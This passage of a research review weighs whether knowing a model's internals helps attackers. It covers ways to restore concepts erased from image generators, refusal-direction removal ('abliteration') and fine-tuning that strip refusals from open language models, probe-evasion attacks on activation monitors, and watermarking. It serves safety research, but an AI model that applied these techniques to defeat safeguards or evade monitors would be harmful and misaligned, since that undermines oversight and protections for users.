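Most of the evidence concerns two erasure methods that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) retrains the denoiser to move away from a concept. For that concept, it reverses the usual exaggerated difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt, and it trains the result into the weights. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target:

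target = ε₀(z_t, ∅) − η [ε₀(z_t, c) − ε₀(z_t, ∅)]

Here ε₀ is the frozen copy's estimate, c is the concept's name in numerical form, ∅ is an empty prompt and η sets the strength. Training adjusts the edited model until its estimate for c is close to the target. Suppose, for one number in the estimate, the frozen copy gives 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". With η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style as strongly as it used to push towards it. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, changes only the other layers.

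UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training. It edits the matrices that turn the words of a prompt into keys and values for cross-attention, so that the erased name produces roughly what a harmless replacement used to produce. If W₀ is one of these matrices before the edit, UCE looks for the W that minimises

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, each with its replacement cᵢ*, and the second over the concepts to keep. A computer can solve this directly. With a single concept c to erase, the answer is

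W = W₀ + (W₀c* − W₀c) cᵀM⁻¹, where M = ccᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ

Under this formula, the edit changes the matrix's output for any text embedding x only by a fixed vector, W₀c* − W₀c, multiplied by the number cᵀM⁻¹x. If that number is zero, the output for x does not change. Even for c itself, the number can be less than 1, in which case the edit moves the concept only part of the way to its replacement. An attacker can therefore look for an x that the edit barely affects but that the rest of the network still associates with the concept.

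### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method might work. The first, guidance-based avoidance, steers the edited model away from the concept when a prompt names it, but the model could still draw the concept if guided to it some other way. The second, destruction-based removal, makes images of the concept unlikely however the generation starts.

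Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the pictures for every method. They then used textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a made-up word from pictures of the concept without changing the model's weights. The rate rose to 71% for UCE and 66% for ESD-x. It stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. But gradient ascent also did a lot of damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in only 52% of its pictures, compared with 75% for UCE.

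On this evidence, UCE and ESD mostly avoid the concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to destroying it. Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute, and some of their other tests don't fit it neatly. One method trains a model to be better at a concept, then subtracts that change from the original weights. Textual inversion recovered the concept from this model only 6% of the time, but the model still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the painting with a piece missing. Textual inversion also had a 6% success rate against STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. When the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the STEREO model finished the picture, the concept appeared 21% of the time. The same test gave 62% for UCE and 3% for gradient ascent.

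A newer test distinguishes ESD from UCE. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) estimates how hard one has to push the generation process, step by step, before an image classifier detects the concept. A stricter version requires a second classifier to agree. In theory, the smallest sufficient push equals −log P, where P is the probability that the model produces the concept unaided, so a deeply erased concept needs a large push. With one classifier, the average push was 258 for five ESD models, 146 for thirteen UCE models, and 4 for Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers the image during generation. ESD never needed a smaller push than UCE on the same concept. It may therefore weaken the concept itself as well as redirect the prompt, a possibility that the word "avoidance" tends to obscure.

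These estimates are useful mainly for ranking models. Zhu's ESD model for nudity produced flagged pictures in 9.8% of attempts. The negative natural log of that rate is about 2.3, but the push estimated with two classifiers was 75.5. In all 18 comparisons between models with the same concept erased, the two-classifier rankings correctly predicted which model would fail more often with ordinary prompts. However, attacks on the text input still succeeded against some models that ranked as deeply erased, so a concept that is hard to reach by one route can still be easy to reach by another.

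The failure rates on plain requests are a useful baseline. Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each model with plain requests for nudity. A detector flagged 88.2% of the pictures from the unedited model, 85.5% with Safe Latent Diffusion, 16.4% with UCE and 9.8% with ESD. The rate was 1.4% with RECE, a method related to UCE that also edits out embeddings that still recover the concept. Repeating a request takes no skill or access to the model's internals. If the attempts are independent, ten requests have an 83% chance of producing at least one flagged picture from the UCE model and a 64% chance from the ESD model.

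### What localized features add

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of localization. Their method, SAE-Audit, requires white-box access to the original and edited models. They train SAEs only on the original model's activations, then use the same features to describe both models. For each feature, they measure how consistently it responds in the original model to the concept and not to a matched replacement (A). They also measure the share of that response that survives the edit (R). They rank the features by A(1 − R), which favours those that tracked the concept before the edit and respond much less to it afterwards.

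The researchers derive one direction from the 30 highest-ranked features and add it to the edited model's activations while it generates a picture. They leave the weights and the prompt unchanged and use the same direction for every prompt. They chose the direction's strength on one set of scenes and tested it on another.

The study covers Stable Diffusion 1.4, six erasure methods and thirteen concepts: four kinds of object, four painters' styles, four characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough prompts on which the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. The table gives the average share of test pictures in which a detector found the erased concept again, which was zero with no intervention.

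| What the researchers added | All 67 pairs | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features ranked by A(1 − R) | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| SAE features chosen by a rule from an SAE-based erasure method | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| SAE features with the largest response in the original model | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Dense mean difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
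| Direction from a linear probe | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Features of a different concept | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random features | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The random features were applied as strongly as the selected ones, so disturbing the model isn't enough to bring the concept back. The comparison with the dense mean difference is more informative, because that direction uses the same matched prompts and the same original model but takes the whole average difference between activations instead of selecting a few features. Selecting features doubled the average recovery from 0.20 to 0.40 under the better of two rules for choosing which layers to change. Under the other rule, the averages were 0.21 for the selected features, 0.07 for the dense difference and 0.02 for random features.

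Shi and colleagues count a pair as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and pass a statistical test. Taking the better result from the two layer rules, 40 of the 67 pairs passed, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. All five recovered style pairs were for Seurat's style, and the detector may have been responding to dots of paint in general. The dense difference did better on styles, including Monet's, where the selected features failed completely. Recovery was also rarer for ESD-u, which doesn't edit the cross-attention layers (5 of 13 pairs), than for the methods that do (35 of 54).

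Detector scores can also overstate the method's success. Some bicycle pictures got perfect scores because repeated bicycle frames filled the image, even though the person in the prompt had disappeared. The edited model also sometimes produced cat fur without a cat, though the detector usually scored those images below its threshold. Of the 40 recovered pairs, 31 also passed a test of whether the picture kept enough of its scene, but that test compares numerical summaries of images and can't confirm that the right object is there.

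Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test scenes before settling the method. The effect was much smaller when they fixed the method first and then made new pictures. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found the concept in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) with the selected features and in none of 48 with random ones, compared with 76% for the same pair in the main study. The new test was harder in one respect, because it kept every prompt, including those on which the original model had failed, and that model scored only 21 of 48. Recovering a third of what the original model could do is still far weaker than the main result, and it would have missed the 20-point threshold.

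The effect was weaker still in a small test on the newer model FLUX. After erasing the English springer spaniel with another method, the researchers found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with selected features, 8 with a random direction and 6 with no intervention. The classifier's average score also rose slightly more with the selected features than with the random direction, but a difference of three pictures is weak evidence that the approach works on current models.

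Human raters were more lenient than the detector. Three raters looked at 20 pictures per condition for the cats erased with UCE. They found a recognisable cat in the requested setting, with the requested relations between the things in it, in 10 of the pictures made with selected features, 1 of those made with random features, and 16 of those from the original model. So the method can restore proper pictures and not just textures, at least for this concept and erasure method.

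The choice of features could probably be improved. On the same 48 new cat prompts, at matched strength, features chosen by a rule from an SAE-based erasure method produced 21 detections, the same number as the original model, while those chosen by the A(1 − R) ranking produced 8. The main results, then, may understate how well localized features can restore a concept, since the rule that worked better here was designed to suppress one.

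### The original model already draws the concept

SAE-Audit doesn't help an attacker who only wants the picture, because it needs the original model, which is public and draws the concepts far more reliably. In the main study, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the test concepts in 89% of the pictures on average, compared with the 40% that Shi and colleagues recovered by editing activations.

The need for the original model also limits what the audit reveals about the edited one. When Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to an edited model and asked for dogs, the detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 of 40 without it. The direction itself evidently carries a good deal of information about cats. A recovered cat therefore shows that the edited model can still turn such a signal into a picture, but not how much information about cats the model had kept by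 itself. Switching off the selected features without adding the original model's values recovered nothing.

An attacker who has the original model might still want a newer version from which somebody erased a concept before improving it in other ways. The attacker might hope that an old direction still works on that version, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this. If a developer erases a concept before releasing any version, outsiders have no original from which to compute the direction. The original alone also doesn't show which concepts its developer chose to erase, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, recovered the exact list for 94 to 100% of the image models in each setting by comparing original and edited weights.

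Shi and colleagues also tried attacks that require no understanding of the model's features. Concept Inversion, a form of textual inversion, learns an embedding from 25 pictures of the concept. It takes about an hour of training per pair and averaged 0.66. An attack that optimises an adversarial prompt separately for each picture averaged 0.42. The comparison with SAE-Audit isn't like for like, because both attacks need more material or computing during the attack, but an attacker cares more about the result.

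The least demanding of these alternatives varies the random noise during generation and needs only the edited model. A single attempt averaged 0.04, but trying 24 settings and keeping the best picture averaged 0.39, almost exactly what the localized features achieved with the better layer rule. Those features need only one picture per prompt, but someone must first train the SAEs, match the prompts and obtain the original model, so an attacker with a few minutes would probably choose the 24 attempts.

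### Readable embeddings against unreadable ones

SubAttack, the attack that Chen and colleagues built from their search of the token embeddings, avoids the dependence on the original model. It needs white-box access to the edited model and a small set of pictures of the concept. Like Concept Inversion, it learns an embedding that makes the edited model reproduce the pictures, but the embedding has to take the form

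v = Σ αᵢvᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

where the vᵢ are the embeddings of tokens already in the vocabulary. Since nothing in the sum is negative, a person can read off the words that contribute most. For a model that had lost garbage trucks, they included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For churches they included "kirk", the Scots word. The more thorough the erasure, the less the embeddings relied on obvious synonyms and the more on indirect associations.

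Concept Inversion is the natural control because it does much the same thing without the readable form. The table gives results for both attacks on nudity, using 900 combinations of prompt and random seed for each model. FMN and SPM are also erasure methods. For the last two columns, Chen and colleagues learned the embedding on the ESD model and then used it on another model.

| Erased with | No attack | Concept Inversion | SubAttack | Concept Inversion, learned on ESD | SubAttack, learned on ESD |
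|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.78% | 85.11% | 97.56% | – | – |
| FMN | 90.00% | 98.33% | 100.00% | 93.00% | 96.89% |
| UCE | 23.00% | 77.22% | 81.67% | 18.33% | 77.00% |
| SPM | 22.56% | 78.33% | 74.89% | 37.56% | 80.44% |

The readable embeddings do clearly better on the ESD model, 97.56% against 85.11%, and slightly worse on the SPM model. The FMN result shows that success rates can be misleading, because the model produced nudity 90% of the time before anyone attacked it. Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison for Van Gogh's style and for churches. SubAttack led by an average of about four percentage points across all twelve combinations.

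Some of that lead may come from extra attempts, because SubAttack learns five embeddings and counts as successful if any of them works, whereas Concept Inversion learns one. SubAttack is also slower, at 54 seconds per picture against 11 when the time spent learning the embeddings is spread over all 900 pictures. An attack that optimises a separate adversarial prompt for each picture took about 15 minutes. On nudity, that attack did worse than SubAttack on the ESD and UCE models, matched it on FMN and did better on SPM, where it reached 83.33%.

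SubAttack's embeddings sometimes transfer between models much better than Concept Inversion's. When learned on the ESD model, SubAttack's embeddings produced nudity on the UCE model 77.00% of the time, while Concept Inversion's did so 18.33% of the time, less often than with no attack. The gap was also large for the SPM model, and for Van Gogh's style on the UCE model. On most other transfers, the two attacks were within a few percentage points of each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that SubAttack picks up associations that every edited model inherited from Stable Diffusion. Consistent with this, its embeddings worked on the original model more than 80% of the time. Because all the models in these transfers descend from Stable Diffusion, the results may not hold for unrelated generators.

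This transfer is less useful in practice than the gap suggests. Someone who can insert an artificial embedding into the UCE model usually has its weights, so they can run Concept Inversion on it directly. That gives 77.22%, nearly the same as the 77.00% from the transferred embeddings. Transfer would matter more if a service hid its weights but let customers upload embeddings. The readable words might also help people write prompts that anyone could type, but the success rates in the table are for embeddings, not for such prompts.

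### Fine-tuning restores concepts too

An attacker with the weights can also change them. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained ESD and UCE models for a few hundred steps, then prompted them for the erased objects. They used two retraining methods, neither of which requires knowing where the model represents the erased concept. One is DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching a generator a new subject from a few example pictures. The other reverses ESD's objective, so that the model learns to move towards the concept.

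The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten kinds of object. The original Stable Diffusion scored 74.88%.

| Erased with | After erasure | After reversing ESD's objective | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

On average, reversing ESD's objective undid its erasure completely. French horns went from appearing in 0% of the pictures to 100%. UCE models were harder to restore, and results varied widely by object. With DreamBooth, chain saws reached 98.5%, but the tench, a fish, reached only 29.5%. Golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of the pictures after UCE's edit, and DreamBooth reduced that to 15%, so a badly chosen retraining method can leave the attacker with less of the concept than before.

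Restoring one object took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the reversed objective, on a single graphics card that a hobbyist could own. Liu and Zhang timed this on cassette players, an odd choice because the original model drew a recognisable one only 6.75% of the time, but the other objects took the same number of training steps.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the concept largely intact. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because DreamBooth can also teach a model subjects it has never seen. To tell whether the training recovered the old concept or taught it again, they would need to give the same training to a model that had never been trained on the object. The difference matters for deciding whether ESD destroys concepts or only avoids them, but much less to an attacker, who can generate the image in either case.

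Shi and colleagues came closest to comparing fine-tuning directly with localized features. On five combinations of concept and erasure method, they ran a fine-tuning attack guided by the original model, using the same test prompts as for their own method. Fine-tuning did better on four of them, even when the localized features had the more favourable choice of layers. For nudity erased with ESD-u, the rates were 76% for fine-tuning and 48% for localized features. For Van Gogh's style erased with ESD-x, they were 100% and 12%. Localized features did better only on cats erased with UCE, with 76% against 61%. Fine-tuning also leaves the attacker with a model that can draw the concept from an ordinary prompt, while SAE-Audit and SubAttack have to supply their direction or embedding every time.

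## Whether refusals and content filters fail more easily once they are understood

Fine-tuning usually brought back an erased image concept at least as well as localized features did. Refusals in language models give stronger evidence that localization is dangerous. When one team tried both methods on the same language models, removing a located direction eliminated refusals better than simple fine-tuning did and damaged the models less. Better fine-tuning narrows the gap, and in some settings it works where direction removal fails.

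### From a forum post to an automatic tool

Removing one direction from a chat model's residual stream mostly stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues announced this finding on the AI Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024, in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The paper that followed, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, covers 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

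Removing the direction, which is the only one of the two experiments that matters to an attacker, tests whether refusal depends on it. Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal.

Other researchers already had many of the ideas behind this work. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes work from about the same time that steered refusal in Llama 2 chat models by adding mean-difference vectors to their activations. Arditi and colleagues added evidence that removing a single direction was enough to stop refusals in many models, along with a permanent edit to the weights that takes little compute. If they had not published this, another group would probably have found it soon.

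People quickly turned the finding into a tool. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edit was popularised in June 2024 by a tutorial on Hugging Face, a site where people share open models. A free program called Heretic later automated it. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, write that Heretic requires no expertise in machine learning, and they regard public editing tools, rather than fine-tuning, as the easy way to strip refusals from a released model. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because someone who fine-tunes a model has to find or write training examples and choose the settings, while Heretic searches for good settings by itself.

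### One direction or several

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) repeated the addition test on two later models and got a much weaker result. At the strength Arditi and colleagues used, adding the direction made Qwen3-14B refuse 33% of harmless prompts and Llama 3.1 70B refuse 24%, counting only coherent answers. At one and a half times that strength, Qwen's rate rose to 53%, but 18% of its answers were gibberish or otherwise broken, and at double strength 91% were. Llama reached only 34% at double strength. Adding the direction is evidently not enough to produce refusals reliably in these models. This is a problem for the claim that a single direction mediates refusal, but it doesn't make removing the direction any less effective.

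According to Young's review, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, and Piras and colleagues got better results by removing several directions than by removing one. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) explains that removing one direction can shift the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts so that they differ along a new direction. An evaluation that removes only one direction may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

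But the extra directions may add little. Young also cites Joad and colleagues, who found several distinct directions, but steering with any of them gave nearly the same balance of refusals on harmful and harmless requests. Another group found one main direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that only adjusted the main one's effect.

Brugere and colleagues compared several attacks on an unprotected Qwen2.5 7B model, scoring the harmfulness of the altered model's answers from 0 to 1. Removing one direction gave 0.80 and Heretic gave 0.85, but the method that Piras and colleagues designed for removing several directions gave only 0.20. Piras and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, so the low score may depend on the model or the settings. Still, removing more directions doesn't always make the attack stronger.

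If developers had learned to spread refusal more widely, newer models should be harder to alter. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model got the same amount of automatic search for an edit, and a cap limited how much the edit could change the model's predictions for the first word of an answer. A separate model then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. After direction removal, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Only the increase for OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between runs. For Gemma, the increase came entirely from one collection of requests for malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets.

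How developers teach a model to refuse may matter more than when they release it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared small models with different degrees of safety built into their original training data. After abliteration, the ordinary model, SmolLM2, lost most of its refusals on harmful prompts, while a version trained on rephrased text with added safety tags lost few.

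Heretic's current default method, which its developer calls Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, adjusts the weights until the outputs of the model's components for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones, without looking for a direction. The developer says that direction removal increasingly fails on new models. Young found some support for this, with one run per model. The newer method did better than direction removal on the newer Gemma and OLMo models, but worse on Qwen. *Fool's Gold* mentions another method, which prunes parts of the network. The 2024 finding may therefore matter less to attackers now than when it appeared, although it helped create the community that developed some of its replacements.

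### Direction removal against fine-tuning

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with both direction removal and fine-tuning. They followed Arditi and colleagues for direction removal and fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant responses. They then asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and used an automatic evaluator to measure how often it complied. They also had another language model rate its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, to check whether the attacks had damaged it.

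The table gives both results on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the models, with averages for all nine on which the researchers tried both methods.

| Model | Compliance: original | Direction removed | Fine-tuned | Answer quality: original | Direction removed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
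| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average of nine | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Direction removal produced more compliance than fine-tuning in all nine models and hardly affected the quality of their answers. Neither method changed the models' knowledge much. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.73 originally, 0.74 after direction removal and 0.73 after fine-tuning.

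This looks like clear marginal uplift, but the fine-tuning was probably weaker than it could have been. In all three harmful examples the paper prints, the assistant agrees to help and then asks the user for more information. Training on such responses may teach a model to ask questions instead of answering, which could also explain some of the lost quality. Harmless data sometimes worked better. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 conversations with only safe responses, many of them refusals. Its compliance rose from 0.00 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 after training on the harmful examples.

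In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models by fine-tuning them. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than 10%. Under its most harmful attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning Llama 3 70B on 64 harmful examples was enough to bring its score to 0.93.

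Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful settings for one kind of fine-tuning reduced Qwen3 8B's score on the ability test from 59% to 18%. An attacker can avoid most of this damage by trying more settings, which takes more computing. Hossain and colleagues don't report results for direction removal, so their study doesn't show how it ranks against fine-tuning.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested refusal-direction removal and fine-tuning on the same 40 harmful prompts, using the same harmfulness score. Removing the refusal direction from the standard Llama 3 8B chat model raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76. After fine-tuning on 400 conversations, at least a fifth of them harmful, every model in the fine-tuning test scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Forty prompts are too few for a fine comparison, but these scores give no evidence that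 direction removal is much stronger than fine-tuning.

Removing a refusal direction costs less than $5, whereas Lermen and colleagues had a budget of under $200 for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023. The difference could matter to someone who wants to alter dozens of models, but both methods are affordable for someone who wants to alter only one.

Direction removal can also fail outright. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't find a usable direction in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model they tried. They also couldn't make a good altered version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, which they had to compress to fit on their hardware. That second failure was due to the limits of their equipment and software, and someone with better resources might succeed. Fine-tuning did work on the 405B model, which knew the most about hazardous biology. It raised the model's compliance on the biology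 questions from 0.03 to 0.80, while answer quality fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

A low refusal rate after abliteration can also make the attacker's gain look larger than it is. In an experiment Young cites, removing one direction raised compliance with unsafe security requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on the security task itself rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young found that models could stay within the cap on changed predictions and still lose general ability.

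Knowing the refusal direction seems to save an attacker some money and the trouble of collecting harmful examples, and to preserve some of the model's quality. The automatic tools may make the attack possible for someone with no technical skill, but the benefit looks modest for anyone who can already fine-tune a model.

### When a model resists one of the attacks

Localization would matter more if developers could make models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers can bypass two training methods meant to do this, TAR and SEAM, by removing a refusal direction, without any fine-tuning. In results Young cites for defences of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker who tried 96 versions of the edit and kept the best succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the unprotected model.

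Here an attack using the located direction defeats a safeguard designed to stop the obvious alternative. But prefilling also got past these defences in the same study. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, which requires no knowledge of the model's internal representations. Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning still works against TAR if the attacker searches for good settings. On the Llama 3 8B chat model, TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks only from 0.85 to 0.79.

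Some of the models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* resisted a new attempt to find and remove a refusal direction, but lost the safety they had learned when they were fine-tuned, even on harmless conversations. Defences that hide or spread the refusal direction are therefore hard to judge without a fine-tuning test. Neither Brugere and colleagues nor Muhamed and colleagues include one.

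### Why hosted models are harder to reach

None of these edits works directly on a model that stays on its developer's computers, because customers usually have only black-box access. Brugere and colleagues note that the developer can also filter requests, limit how many each customer sends, monitor for misuse and withdraw access.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show how much access to a model's internals can matter, although their example concerns hazardous knowledge rather than refusals. They trained a Llama 3 8B model to forget dangerous biology, which reduced its score on a test of the subject from 0.70 to 0.26. The best of five attacks that only changed the input raised the score to 0.28, while the best attack that changed the model's activations or weights raised it to 0.66. The improvement came mainly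 from fine-tuning, which was generally especially effective at restoring lost knowledge in their experiments.

Attackers can also fine-tune some hosted models, because companies sometimes let customers train a private copy. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests. Companies can screen uploaded examples, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways of disguising harmful training data. Customers who can fine-tune a model but can't see inside it can't use a refusal direction, so fine-tuning, which doesn't require locating refusal within the model, can be used against more models.

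Research on refusal directions could still affect hosted models through prompts. The abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a request to make a model comply, work partly by suppressing the refusal direction. In principle, an attacker could search an open model for prompts that suppress the direction, then try them on a hosted one. But researchers had found effective suffixes by automatic search before anyone explained them this way. To show that knowing the direction helps attackers, a study would have to find that prompts chosen with it succeed more often on a hosted model than prompts from an ordinary search, given the same number of attempts.

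### Filters that read prompts and images

A filter that checks prompts or finished outputs is separate from the generator, so an attacker who maps the generator's concepts learns little about what the filter will miss. The attacker has to study the filter itself or keep trying inputs until something gets through.

The first public version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, came with an image filter, but the developers had not documented what it blocked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter computed an embedding of each finished image and blocked the image if its embedding was too close to any of 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. The developers had published those embeddings but not the words behind them, so the researchers computed embeddings for a large number of candidate words and looked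 for matches. The words they recovered were about sexual content, and the filter ignored violence and gore.

The gap mattered to people who were building websites on Stable Diffusion and assumed the filter covered disturbing images in general. Attackers gained much less from it, because anyone who ran the model on their own computer could already leave the filter out, and a website's customer who wanted a violent picture only had to ask for one. Rando and colleagues concluded that developers should document such safeguards fully so that others could help improve them.

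This is good evidence for openness about what a filter covers, but weak evidence about interpretability, because the researchers matched words to a published list of numbers and didn't need to know how the network inside the filter represented anything.

### Filters that read activations

An activation-based filter, often a linear probe, needs little extra computation because the generator has already computed the activations. It may also detect a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, provided the model's activations represent the request as harmful. MacDiarmid and colleagues, for example, used a probe of this kind to detect deliberately planted flaws.

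Barez and colleagues warned that an attacker who knows which features such a filter monitors could in principle avoid them. Experiments suggest that these filters are fragile when the attacker has full access. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues showed that an attacker can change a model's activations enough to evade a filter while the model still behaves as the attacker wants. Against probes for harmfulness, their attacks often reduced the share of harmful cases detected from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. On a more complex task, writing database queries, evading the filter made the model perform worse.

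Bailey and colleagues used optimisation to search for activations that the filter would pass. This attack requires white-box access to the model, a copy of the filter and computing power, but as with fine-tuning, the attacker does not need to understand what any feature means.

As a defence, Brugere and colleagues trained models so that activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped along the refusal direction. The models still refused the harmful prompts. A filter that read only that direction would presumably stop working on such a model, although they didn't test such a filter. If a provider allows fine-tuning, a customer might be able to produce a similar overlap on purpose.

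Other research is more encouraging for filters. Young and *Fool's Gold* cite evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A provider might therefore be able to detect harmful requests even in a private copy whose owner has trained away the refusals. The provider would have to check whether the harmfulness signal survives that training, probably for each new model.

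None of this work provides evidence that interpretability has helped anyone defeat a deployed filter. Bailey and colleagues attacked research models whose filters they could inspect in full, and Rando and colleagues didn't use interpretability. A convincing test would tell only one of two attackers which features a real service's filter uses, then give both the same number of attempts to defeat it.

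## Whether knowledge of a model's internals helps remove watermarks

A watermark doesn't prevent generation, so an attacker often already has the finished image or text and only needs to change it until the detector no longer finds the mark. This may not require any knowledge of the generator's internals. Such knowledge matters more to someone who has downloaded a model with a watermark built into its weights and wants to alter the model once so that none of its outputs carry the mark.

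Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* that China mandates watermarks on AI-generated content and that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act includes machine-readable marking among its transparency rules. Article 50 of the act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. The method has to be robust and reliable as far as that is technically feasible, so what the law requires depends partly on how robust a mark can be.

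### Where developers put the mark

The simplest place to put a watermark is in the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google has used on more than ten billion images and video frames. One network, the encoder, adds a hidden signal that leaves the picture nearly identical, and a second, the decoder, estimates whether a picture contains the signal. Training teaches the decoder to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones even after random crops, compression and other everyday edits, and limits how much the encoder may change the picture. The signal can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the product or customer. A version for Google's partners fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

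The encoder works on any picture, so Google can use one system for all its generators. According to Google's own paper, SynthID adds the watermark after the image is generated, although Cao and colleagues class it among the watermarks that a model adds during generation. But people who download a model can leave the encoder out. In the open-source release of Stable Diffusion, the watermark depended on a single line of code.

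Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, moved the mark into the generator's image decoder. They first train an extractor network that can read 48 hidden bits from a picture, even an edited one. They then keep the extractor fixed and retrain the image decoder until the extractor finds the same chosen 48 bits in every picture the decoder produces. This training minimises

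L = L_m + λL_i

where L_m penalises wrong bits, L_i penalises visible differences from the original decoder's picture, and λ sets the balance. It takes about a minute on one graphics card, and the denoiser stays as it was.

To test a picture, the developer counts how many of the extracted bits match the signature. If the picture is unrelated to the model, each bit should match half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance of at least τ matches is

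P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed from k = τ to 48

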